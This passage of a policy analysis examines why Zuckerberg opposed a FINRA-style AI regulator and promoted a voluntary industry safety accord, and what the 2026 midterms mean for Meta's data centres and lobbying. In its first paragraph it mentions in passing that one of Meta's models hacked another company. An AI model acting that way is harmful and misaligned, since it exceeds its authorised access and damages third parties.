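Meta also had less to gain from a permanent regulator than some of its rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic could hope that settled rules would prevent more government interventions like those in June. The government is not known to have done anything similar to Meta. A regulator could have given Meta some credibility after one of its models hacked another company, but Zuckerberg apparently did not think that outweighed the drawbacks.

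Data centres are probably Meta's largest stake in Washington, although the FINRA-style body would have had no say over them. According to Mediafax, Zuckerberg wants Trump's support for building and powering them. In his essay, he complained that it was harder to build infrastructure in the United States than in China. The same day, he announced a $1 billion fund for American communities where Meta owns and operates data centres, with money for teachers, first responders, and energy and water systems. Trump made a similar announcement at the September lunch about helping schools or reducing energy costs, though there is no evidence that he took the idea from Meta.

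With so much money at stake, Zuckerberg had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump. Trump was unlikely to want a regulator, so opposing one carried little risk for that relationship. If Zuckerberg had supported one, he might have lost some of Trump's goodwill and would have helped his rivals' plan.

### A cheap substitute or the best available deal?

Zuckerberg's conduct can be read cynically, as replacing outside supervision with a pledge that requires little of Meta, or charitably, as winning agreement on checks all six signers could accept when no binding rule was expected.

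Zuckerberg's August essay helps both sides. He announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He did not think he or anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He encouraged other companies to do something similar and said an "industry-wide version of this process" would be helpful.

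That was seven weeks before the accord. Gold's source said Zuckerberg started thinking about the pledge at the state dinner, but he had clearly been thinking about common rules for the industry before then. He may have decided only at the dinner to turn them into a pledge the companies could sign.

The accord's requirement for a board committee arguably changed little for Meta, which had already given its directors a similar job. The company had also published a safety framework. The accord does not delay releases, restrict open models or require a company to publish what its auditor finds. The main new burden for Meta is an external auditor, and the company can choose a lenient one.

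Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide process before officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Meta in mid-August, so the presentation did not prompt his suggestion. He could still have been responding to Hassabis's essay, which had been public since July.

The accord is also weaker than what Zuckerberg had announced for Meta. Its committees receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require them to approve the criteria for a release. If Zuckerberg's draft included that requirement and another company objected, he seems to have sought a stronger accord. If he left it out himself, he asked less of his rivals than he had publicly recommended.

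The timing does not fit a straightforward swap, because the FINRA-style plan had stalled by mid-September, before the state dinner, and Zuckerberg no longer needed a pledge to defeat it. A pledge could still have discouraged Trump's staff from reviving the plan, or made it easier for Congress to wait. The proposed body's testing would also have been voluntary at first, so the supervisor that the companies escaped in August might have become powerful later but was not about to bind them.

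A more serious problem with the charitable reading is that Zuckerberg had helped create the situation that supposedly limited him. According to the headline of Constantin's article, every binding AI review proposed in Washington had ended up voluntary. That suggests a binding rule had little chance, but Zuckerberg spoke to Trump against the body and reportedly against the May order too. He deserves less credit for finding the best remaining option if he had argued against the better ones. Senators were also negotiating over compulsory review before the midterms, so a binding rule was still possible, although Congress could not have passed one in September.

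The cynical reading explains Zuckerberg's conduct in August better than his conduct in September. In August he had a chance to ask for a fairer regulator and preferred to have none, or at least one run by people who shared Trump's outlook. By late September nobody was about to force anything on Meta, yet he proposed a text that would require it to hire an outside auditor. He probably wanted light rules throughout and thought companies should check themselves more carefully. Those views are compatible, and both suited Meta.

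Better evidence could come from the draft and from what Meta does next.

| Evidence | Would suggest a cheap substitute | Would suggest the best available deal |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's first draft | No stronger than the final text | Stronger, with other companies or officials removing terms |
| Meta's lobbying on the Senate bill | Citing the accord as a reason to reject any law | Supporting a law that at least makes the accord's steps compulsory |
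| Meta's auditor | Narrow access and no published findings | Wide access and freedom to publish |
| A safety problem just before a release | Meta releases the model anyway | Meta delays it at its own expense |

The draft would be the most useful evidence of his motives in September, and several companies should have copies. Later evidence is less direct, because Zuckerberg could change his mind or come under new pressure. Meta's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2026 is due in January, but companies do not have to disclose in such reports whether they supported or opposed a bill. If Meta hires the auditor by 31 December, the deadline reported by CNA, that would also prove little on its own, since all six companies agreed to do so.

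### After the midterms

The Democrats won a majority in the next House of Representatives, which meets in January, about three months after Zuckerberg spoke with Johnson at the state dinner. Johnson will almost certainly lose the speakership then, and with it most of his power to decide whether the House votes on AI rules. His likely successor is Hakeem Jeffries, who called the accord "entirely unenforceable".

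The new majority could also cause trouble for Meta's data centres. Exame's *A executiva que aproximou Zuckerberg de Trump tem um novo desafio* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that House members are examining the confidentiality agreements Meta made with local governments while negotiating over sites. On 2 December Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill that would set federal rules for new data centres and give communities more say in them, but it is not yet law.

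Trump's friendship remains valuable to Meta because he can still veto bills and tell federal agencies to issue permits faster, but he cannot stop a House committee from holding hearings or issuing subpoenas. Zuckerberg's influence has worked best when one person could stop a policy, as Trump could with the May order and the FINRA-style body. It is much less useful against dozens of representatives whose constituents dislike data centres.

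Meta's recent appointments make this harder. Besides Kaplan and Powell McCormick, it hired a former Trump trade adviser to run its legal team and gave a former Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission a senior policy job. Mediafax compared Powell McCormick's role to that of Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, whose close ties to the Democratic Party helped the company deal with politicians and regulators. An executive with Democratic ties like Sandberg's would probably be more useful to Meta in dealing with the House in 2027.

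Some Democrats may not want a fight with the technology giants. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026) reproduces an August article about Juleanna Glover, an adviser to chief executives who wanted the party to leave most of these companies alone. She had watched Joe Biden's team ignore Musk in 2020 and thought a friendly call might have helped. Some Democrats could reasonably conclude that driving Zuckerberg closer to Trump would be a mistake.

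But public opinion gives them reasons to be tough. Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) reports that the backlash against data centres was already growing in both parties in August. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang* describes voters who worry about their jobs and about special deals for political insiders. Zuckerberg's closeness to Trump, which helped him in August and September, now gives Democrats an easy line of attack.

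Some of Meta's largest legal risks were outside Trump's control. New Mexico has won nearly $1 billion in damages from the company, and four other states went to trial in August seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Khaleej Times.
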